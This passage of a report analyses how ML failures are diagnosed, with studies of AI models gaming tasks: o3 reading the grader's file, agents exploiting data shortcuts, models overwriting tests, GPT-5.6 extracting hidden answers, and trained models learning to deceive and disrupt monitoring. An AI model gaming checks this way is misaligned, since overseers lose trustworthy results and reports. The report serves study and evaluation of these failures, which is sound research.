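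Among the models that reveal their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with a written justification, typically that the exploit would save time. The instructions did not forbid reading the grader's file, so a model that read it to save time may not have considered it off limits. These justifications are therefore weaker evidence than o3's "no" that a model knew the exploit was off limits.

Models newer than those in the two studies behave in similar ways. Rogero cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts in an early version of one test. He also describes the July 2026 attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as an apparent attempt to cheat on tests.

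### Shortcuts in the data that an agent can name

A language model can also exploit the kind of pattern that misleads an image classifier. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to write programs that learn from tables of numbers, and planted a shortcut in each table. In one task, the rows come from a number of sources, such as users or devices, and the quantity to predict is

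y = βᵀx + b + noise

where x is a row's list of features, βᵀx is a weighted sum of them, and b is a fixed amount that belongs to the source. The features reveal nothing about b.

Suppose the sources are households, b typically differs from zero by 3, and the noise is typically 1. A program that does the task as intended predicts βᵀx and has a typical error of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. A program that looks up the household's earlier values also captures b, so its error is close to 1. But this works only because the same households appear in the training and test tables. In a hidden test with new households, the program would have no earlier values to look up.

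This is the two-hospital problem in another form, except that the agents could often describe the shortcut they were using.

Language models acting as judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Their instructions also covered programs that ordinary optimisation had led to rely on a shortcut, so the figure does not measure knowing violations. In half of the runs, the agents' instructions made a low error the goal and did not warn against this kind of shortcut, so an agent could look up a household's earlier values without breaking a stated rule.

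The other half of the runs are better evidence because they included a warning against such shortcuts. With the warning, the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the fall came from GPT-5.4, whose rate dropped from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

Prasad and colleagues also had a judge look for signs of awareness in the runs that both original judges had classified as reward hacking. It found them in at least 88% of these runs for six of the seven agents. But they counted praise for the shortcut as awareness. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its runs and questioned whether it was valid in 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. To meet the criterion, an agent must recognise that the user wouldn't want it to use a pattern, not just notice that the pattern predicts the answer.

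### Gaming a reward and gaming a task

People use "reward hacking" for two different things. The boat exploited the reward that trained it, but o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, as METR points out in a footnote. In this report, "task gaming" means cheating on a task stated in the model's instructions, as o3 did, whatever in training caused the habit.

Showing that a system exploited a faulty training reward requires knowing what the reward was, whereas task gaming can be shown from just the instructions and a record of what the model did. The two often occur together. For example, a model does both if training rewards it for passing tests and it learns to pass them by tampering with them.

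A faulty reward can also teach a model a habit that isn't a way of cheating on a user's task. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality. It scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the chatbot learned to mention them more often. Developers then trained new models on those answers, which strengthened the habit.

METR thinks o3's behaviour is evidence that it learned during training to cheat because cheating earned a higher reward. This is plausible, but experiments show that models can come to game tasks in other ways, including from data.

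### Cheating learned from documents

Language models learn from a large collection of text before developers train them to follow instructions. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether text about cheating affects what a model later does, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated two sets of fictional documents about Claude, Anthropic's own model, one describing a Claude that always games its reward when it can and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of cheating, and both used words related to reward hacking about equally often.

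They trained models further on documents about either a cheating Claude or an honest one, then gave them tasks that tempted them to do things like exaggerate a product's strengths. The largest model in one series gamed 4.7% of the tasks before this training, 9.1% after the documents about cheating, and 3.5% after those about honesty. For a version of Claude Haiku, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. The pattern did not hold for every model, since one did not cheat more after the documents about cheating and another did not cheat less after those about honesty.

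More serious cheating remained rare. After simple training that rewarded only the format of its answers, the Haiku model trained on the first set tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model that had seen neither set. More realistic later training removed this difference, though some smaller effects survived. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used far more text on this one subject than a model would normally see all at once.

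The documents caused the cheating without rewarding it, but "dataset bias" is an awkward name for this. A skewed sample normally gives a system a wrong picture of the world. These documents contained a false claim about the model itself, and training the model on them made that claim slightly more accurate.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that training a model only on honest solutions made it cheat more. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, with a prompt that urged it to pass every test, even by writing special cases for wrong ones. The model wrote such special cases in 28% of its answers. The researchers discarded those answers, checked that the rest were honest, and trained the model on the honest answers without the prompt that encouraged cheating.

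On new problems of the same kind, the trained model wrote special cases more often than before training. When the encouraging prompt stayed in place during training, the model wrote them less often. Both versions learned only from correct outcomes.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, although every answer was honest in the end. Write H for reasoning of this kind. The encouraging prompt made H common, and the researchers then presented the same passages as responses to an ordinary prompt. As a result,

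P(H | ordinary prompt) in training > P(H | ordinary prompt) beforehand

The final answers were all labelled correctly, but the sample of reasoning was skewed. This is a form of dataset bias by the definition used for photographs and X-rays, and it led to task gaming.

The experiment used one kind of task and only 146 training examples, and it did not test training on the answers without the reasoning. The effect depended on the model's initial behaviour. GPT-4.1 already wrote special cases often, and training on the same material made it do so less, though the reduction was smaller than when the encouraging prompt stayed in place. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, but the experiment does show that one can't infer a faulty reward from cheating alone.

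### When the prompt allows the hack

An early Anthropic study examined whether specification gaming could develop into more worrying behaviour. According to Hu and colleagues, models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks gamed the remaining tasks more, and sometimes altered their own reward function.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, describes models that learned to exploit programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Rogero reports that the models also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed such behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

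The researchers got better results with inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was allowed. The model could still learn the exploit, but using it no longer broke its instructions, and the habit did not spread to other behaviour in the same way. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why the method works and that later research has found gaps in it.

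This gives the criterion some support. An exploit can earn the same reward with or without permission, so a test based only on the action and its score would treat the two cases alike. But the model learned different things from the two, which suggests that it matters whether an action departs from the stated task. The perfect-label experiment fits this, since removing an encouragement to cheat from the training prompt raised the rate of cheating even though the answers did not change.

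Neither result requires a model to have intentions. A model may have learned from ordinary text that people who break one rule often break others. Permitting the exploit would then weaken the model's association between it and breaking other rules.

### What a model's own account shows

One objection to the criterion is that a model's statements about its behaviour are weak evidence of what caused that behaviour. METR asked o3 about its plan after o3 had produced it. The answer shows that o3 could recognise the plan as unwanted, but not that this recognition played any part when it made the plan. People can also agree afterwards that they broke a rule they weren't thinking about at the time.

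Reasoning written before an action is better evidence, but it has similar problems. With OpenAI's help, METR searched o3's private reasoning in 2,752 earlier queries and read a small selection of the results. The passages it examined matched the explanations o3 had given openly, which makes it less likely that o3 produced those explanations only for an audience. But the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* paper warns that written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer, and 28% of the exploits it recorded came with no stated rationale. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models with more reinforcement learning mentioned opportunities to game more often, but could not tell whether the models considered these opportunities more often or only wrote about them more.

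Researchers can measure activity inside the network instead of relying on what models write. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories, none about cheating, to find a pattern of activity that appears when a task is going badly. When they gave models very difficult or impossible programming tasks, this activity rose over the turns before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, which is evidence that the activity helps cause cheating. Reducing it further made the model interpret failed tests as passed.

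The result doesn't fully carry over to other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the activity distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes, but not from honest failures. The pattern also tracks how badly the task is going, which is different from an intention to cheat. *U-Space* (2026) presents an internal measure that separates answers that game a stated metric from honest answers to the same tasks. The measure worked on three models and on methods of cheating that weren't used to build it. The paper concludes that this measure doesn't reveal an intent to cheat either.

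A related objection is that words such as "cheat" attribute too much to a program, because in everyday use a cheat knows the rule and chooses to break it. If a model reads the grader's file because that is the quickest way to finish, calling this cheating assumes a motive that nobody has shown. METR puts the word in quotation marks when it first uses it.

A purely neutral description, such as "an unintended action with a high score", can leave out too much. It applies equally to o3 and to the boat, although o3 could say that its plan was not what the user wanted and the boat's program could not. A description is clearer if it states separately what a system did, what was scored, and what the system could represent of the intended task. In one of METR's examples, o3 returned the scoring program's own answer, METR scored it on speed and correctness, and o3 could identify the plan as unwanted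 when asked. These facts can all be checked without settling whether o3 has motives.

### Changing the instructions

Researchers can also test the role of knowledge by changing what they tell the model. If a model games a task because the instructions are unclear, clearer instructions should stop it. METR tested this on one task by running o3 twenty times with each version of the prompt and counting how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results.

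| Addition to the prompt | Share of runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With only 20 runs for each prompt, the differences could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that asking for the intended method increases cheating. The results do make misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for most of the cheating on this task. The last version was somewhat contrived, and METR says o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

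Results differed on other tasks. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in the programming ones. When they told models to skip impossible tasks, invented answers to the empty file fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Many of those answers may therefore have come from pressure to submit something. Offering models a way out helped less with the faulty programming tests.

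If an instruction stops the exploit, the model must have been able to represent the rule and follow it. Before the instruction, it may not have treated the exploit as forbidden, or it may have given the user's wishes too little weight. If a clear instruction fails, something other than unclear wording must keep the behaviour going. An ordinary X-ray classifier can't be tested this way because it can't receive an instruction to ignore the hospital.

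Rogero reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained o3 on statements about what users and developers want and what the grading program rewards. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training progressed. This is more direct evidence than o3's own account, because the researchers changed the information the model had and observed what it did.

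## How the label changes the diagnosis and the repair

Changing one factor while holding the rest fixed, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did with o3, can show whether a failure comes from the data, the objective, the learner or the instructions, and so which repair is worth making.

### Six tests on one invented failure

Suppose an internet provider trains a language model to help customers who have lost their connection. The model can suggest steps to the customer or book an engineer. Its training reward is 1 if the customer doesn't write again within 24 hours and 0 otherwise. In training, 80% of the faults are in the customer's router, which a restart usually fixes, and 20% are damaged lines, which need an engineer. In the region where the provider launches the service, half the faults are damaged lines.

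Only 20 of every 100 customers with damaged lines have a working connection a week after contacting the service. The model told most of the others to restart the router and wait two days. Its training data may have included too few damaged lines, or it may have learned that customers who are waiting don't write back.

The provider can start by scoring the failures with the original reward, using records that the model can't edit. Of the 80 customers whose problem wasn't fixed, 68 didn't write again within a day, so the bad advice earned the reward 85% of the time. Booking an engineer earned it only 60% of the time, because customers often wrote back to change the appointment. The reward therefore favours the bad advice. If the bad advice had scored worse than booking an engineer, the data or the learner would be the more likely cause.

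Next, the provider tests a suspected cue, a red light on the wall socket, which is a sign of a damaged line. It takes 100 requests that give no hint of where the fault is and makes a second version of each that mentions the red light. The model tells customers to wait in response to 10 of the original requests and 80 of the altered ones. It evidently recognises that the line is damaged and responds by telling the customer to wait. If the two numbers had been the same, the model might not have learned what the red light means.

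This kind of test shows what a system relies on, but not whether relying on it is a mistake. Researchers found that highlighting skin lesions in purple ink made a commercial classifier more likely to call them malignant. Branwen points out that ordinary training photographs contain such ink too, so the result doesn't prove that the training set was biased.

The provider then retrains the model on a set of customers, half of whom have damaged lines. Separately, it retrains the model with a new reward, which is 1 if the connection works a week later. It also tries both changes together. The table shows how many of 100 customers with damaged lines have a working connection after a week.

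| Training customers | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20% damaged lines | 20 | 75 |
| 50% damaged lines | 15 | 92 |

With the original reward, more damaged lines only gave the model more practice at putting customers off. The new reward did most of the work, but better data then added another 17 repairs. A provider that had tried only the new data would have wrongly concluded that the mix of customers didn't matter. (As with padded answers, the two tests are harder to separate when the reward itself comes from data.)

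Training a stronger learner is a less decisive test. Suppose a larger model, trained with the original reward and customers, earns more reward but repairs only 12 lines. Pan and colleagues found this pattern for five of their nine proxies, and it suggests that the smaller model's failure was not a lack of ability. But a stronger learner would also choose the hospital rule for the two invented hospitals, so a failure to improve doesn't show whether the sample is skewed or the reward is wrong. An improvement doesn't show that the reward is right either, since stronger models in SpecBench gamed less even though the exploits remained.

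Finally, the provider can restate the instructions, telling the model to book an engineer whenever the socket light is red and never to ask such customers to wait. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes gaming in training and in use as the same gap between what people specified and what they meant, found in the reward during training and in the task description during use. If the new instruction raises the number of repairs from 20 to 55, the model could already follow the rule, but a habit from training still gets in the way for many customers. It makes sense to try this test first, because it takes minutes and retraining may take weeks.

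### Matching the repair to the finding

| Finding | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The failure scores badly on the original objective, and data that break the suspected link reduce it | Skewed sample | Collect or reweight data so that the cue no longer gives away the answer |
| The failure scores well, and a different target reduces it on the same data | Wrong target | Predict or reward something closer to the intended task |
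| The failure scores well only because of a gap in the software or the rules | Loophole | Close the gap and keep the target |
| The intended rule fits the data at least as well as the shortcut, and a different learner finds it | Learner's preference | Change the loss or the network's design, or retrain its last layer |
| A clearer instruction stops the failure | Unclear instructions | State the rule, then test the model on tasks the rule doesn't mention |

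The kind of new data needed depends on the shortcut. A fair sample removes a cue like the photographer's signature, but breaking a link that exists in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water, takes a deliberately unrepresentative sample. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the misleading ones, so sharper X-rays might help where additional blurred ones would not.

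Closing a loophole is often the easiest repair, but it leaves the incentive in place. When Charles Ofria randomised the test inputs for his digital organisms, they evolved another way to pass. Similarly, if the internet provider banned the phrase "wait two days" from replies to customers, the model might start producing "wait until the weekend" instead.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

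The wrong label can lead people to collect data they don't need. One example comes from American health systems, which use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

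The researchers had the algorithm's scores and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. They simulated a fairer choice by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

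The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5% by risk score, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Write R for the risk score, C for the cost, H for the number of chronic illnesses and E for an average. Then, roughly,

E(C | R, Black) = E(C | R, White)

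but

E(H | R, Black) > E(H | R, White)

The two statements are compatible because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons such as poorer access to care, distrust and discrimination. If a White patient with certain needs costs $8,000, a Black patient with similar needs might cost about $6,200, and an accurate prediction of cost will rank the second patient lower. Adding accurate records to the training data would only make that ranking more certain.

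To test the choice of target, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients, each to predict a different quantity. They tested the algorithms on the one-third of the data they had held back. The table describes the patients that each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of these patients who are Black |
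|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing only the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The algorithm that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on a much larger dataset of 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the sample and training process but switched to a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

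Obermeyer and colleagues describe the repair as changing the data given to the algorithm, "specifically, the labels we give it". That is accurate, but a developer who heard only that the data were biased might try to add more Black patients to the sample. By the definition of dataset bias used here, the sample was sound, because the link between the records and later costs still held when the algorithm was used. The mistake was to use cost as a proxy for need. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since it depends on doctors having diagnosed them, but the researchers also found worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function in Black patients than in white patients with the same risk scores.

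### Removing one bias at a time

A repair can also fail because it corrects a single skewed cue when the system is gaming the score. Reward models often favour long answers, so a developer might subtract points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model being trained may then exploit another cue instead.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.85 points for every 100 words and takes off 0.1 for a hesitant tone. A 20-word caveat gains 0.17 for length and loses 0.1 for tone, so including it raises the score. If the developer removes the reward for length, the caveat only loses points, so training favours leaving it out. The answers become more confident even though the developer didn't change the penalty for hesitancy.

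Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against an existing reward model, with the reward

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

λ sets the size of the penalty, and there were four training runs at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The AUC of its confidence, the probability that it was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one, fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the measured rate of sycophancy stayed the same.

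The runs without a penalty kept their original confidence and factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. How it caused them is less certain, because confidence rose only slightly and shorter answers may also leave a small model less room to work out a fact. The experiment used one language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could be quite different with others.

The paper also proves, more generally, that tests on a fixed set of answers, which most benchmarks for reward models use, can't determine how such a repair will turn out. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases that are identical on such a set but lead to different outcomes after training. In the first, the repair works. In the second, quality improves but a different bias grows. In the third, another bias grows and quality doesn't improve. In the fourth, the correction removes something useful. Even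 perfect knowledge of the quality of each fixed answer wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the outcome depends on answers that the language model has yet to write.

This weakens some of the evidence for PRISM and DynaCF, because RM-Bench uses a fixed set of answers. To show that a repair worked, developers would also have to examine answers produced with the reward model before and after the repair, checking their quality and whether other biases grew. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and trying two or more starting models. None of 30 published works on such repairs reported enough to rule out a substitution.

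A low average correlation between length and reward can hide a length bias. One published correction cut the average strength of that correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 on a standard set of prompts. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, four of the corrected models now tended to score shorter answers higher. In three of those four, the correlation with length was stronger than the original one.

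### How to count a run that cheats

The label also affects measurement. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

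| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. To see why they differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the five runs are discarded and 80% if they count as success. Its estimated time horizon could be below or above 40 hours, depending on how cheating is counted.

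A run in which the model cheated can be counted as a failure, counted as a success, or discarded, and each choice slightly changes what the score measures. Counting it as a failure measures how often the model did the task as intended, but may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task. Counting it as a success measures how often the model gets past the checker. Discarding such runs may skew the sample, because models often cheat more on harder tasks. In METR's case, discarding them left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

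The result also depends on how much of the cheating is detected, because METR's usual method counts undetected cheating as success. Belenky and colleagues cite figures for a language-model judge that examined recorded runs, with a threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 62% of the exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the commands and their results.

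METR published newer capability evaluations in November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks should help measure models that are too capable for the old tasks, but they don't settle how to count a run in which the model cheats.

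### When the test is wrong

A flawed benchmark can also cause a low score. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. For each problem, the model is given the code and a description of a bug, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

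The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems reviewed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description didn't specify, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. A model that solved all the rest would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Someone who blamed the models for the remaining failures might have spent months trying to improve them when the tests needed fixing.

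But some models could pass the flawed tests because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included a parameter from the software's release notes, which the tests required but the description didn't. Seeing the solutions in training made scores too high, while the flawed tests made them too low, so correcting only one of these errors could make the benchmark more misleading.

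OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken as well. Some tests are too strict, while others are so lax that an incomplete solution can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. The faulty tests need rewriting, but preventing the copying requires removing the histories.

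### Whether mistakes supply their own correction

Branwen argues that dataset bias tends to be "self-limiting" because the mistakes a system makes from skewed data become counterexamples for its next round of training. He also argues that if the problem were common and serious, people could name many deployed systems that it had made useless.

The first argument works when somebody finds out the right answer, records it and uses it in training. A CoinRun agent that keeps learning after the coin moves meets these conditions automatically, because it gets no reward for running past the coin.

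In the example of the two invented hospitals, the original training set had 1,000 patients. The hospital rule was right for 900 of them and the lung rule for 850. Now 500 new patients arrive at each hospital, and half of each group are ill. The hospital rule sends everyone at A for further tests and everyone at B home. If doctors later check all 1,000 new patients, they will find that the hospital rule was right for 500 and the lung rule for about 850. Over both sets of patients, the lung rule is right for about 1,700 and the hospital rule for 1,400, so retraining on both sets should fix the problem.

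Suppose instead that doctors check only the patients whom the rule flags, and record everyone at B as healthy. The hospital rule then appears to be right about the 250 ill people at A and all 500 people at B, a total of 750 new patients. The lung rule appears to be right about 425 at A and only 250 at B, where every ill person it finds counts as a false alarm. Over both sets, the hospital rule still scores higher, by 1,650 to 1,525, because the training data now includes its mistakes at B as correct answers.

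Missing follow-up also weakens Branwen's second argument, because nobody will report failures that don't appear in the records. His own proposal to try the skin cancer classifier in several hospitals avoids this problem, because it includes following up on every case, whatever the classifier predicted.

The health algorithm produced almost no corrective data of this kind. Each year's bills matched its predictions for both groups, so its developers could have retrained it on new bills indefinitely without seeing an error. Retraining might even have reinforced the ranking, because Obermeyer and colleagues note that the extra-care programmes raise some costs, such as primary care costs, which could make the patients already chosen look needier the following year. The case is consistent with Branwen's claim, because the fault was in the target and he says that more data can't fix such faults.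 But it shows the danger of applying the claim to a failure mislabelled as dataset bias.

### Who should have prevented it

If dataset bias causes a failure, the obvious people to question are those who collected the sample or accepted it without checking, though the fault may lie elsewhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that an attacker can deliberately plant a misleading pattern in the data.

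If the target was wrong, responsibility moves to whoever decided what the system should predict or maximise. For the health algorithm, that was the manufacturer, but others made similar choices. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar algorithms, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used ones by how well they predicted cost. An inspection limited to the training records and the accuracy of the predictions could have found no one at fault.

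Relying on the doctors who made many of the final decisions would also be a mistake, because they corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that choosing at random among patients with similar risk scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2%. The doctors' involvement therefore doesn't excuse the choice of target.

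When a model cheats, its developer and the people running the task may both have something to fix, although the word "cheating" can make the model sound solely responsible. The model can't compensate anyone or redesign the test. The developer chose the training that produced the behaviour, and the people running the task may have left the answers accessible to the model. METR counts both exploiting a bug and breaking a task's rules as cheating, and it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models do either.
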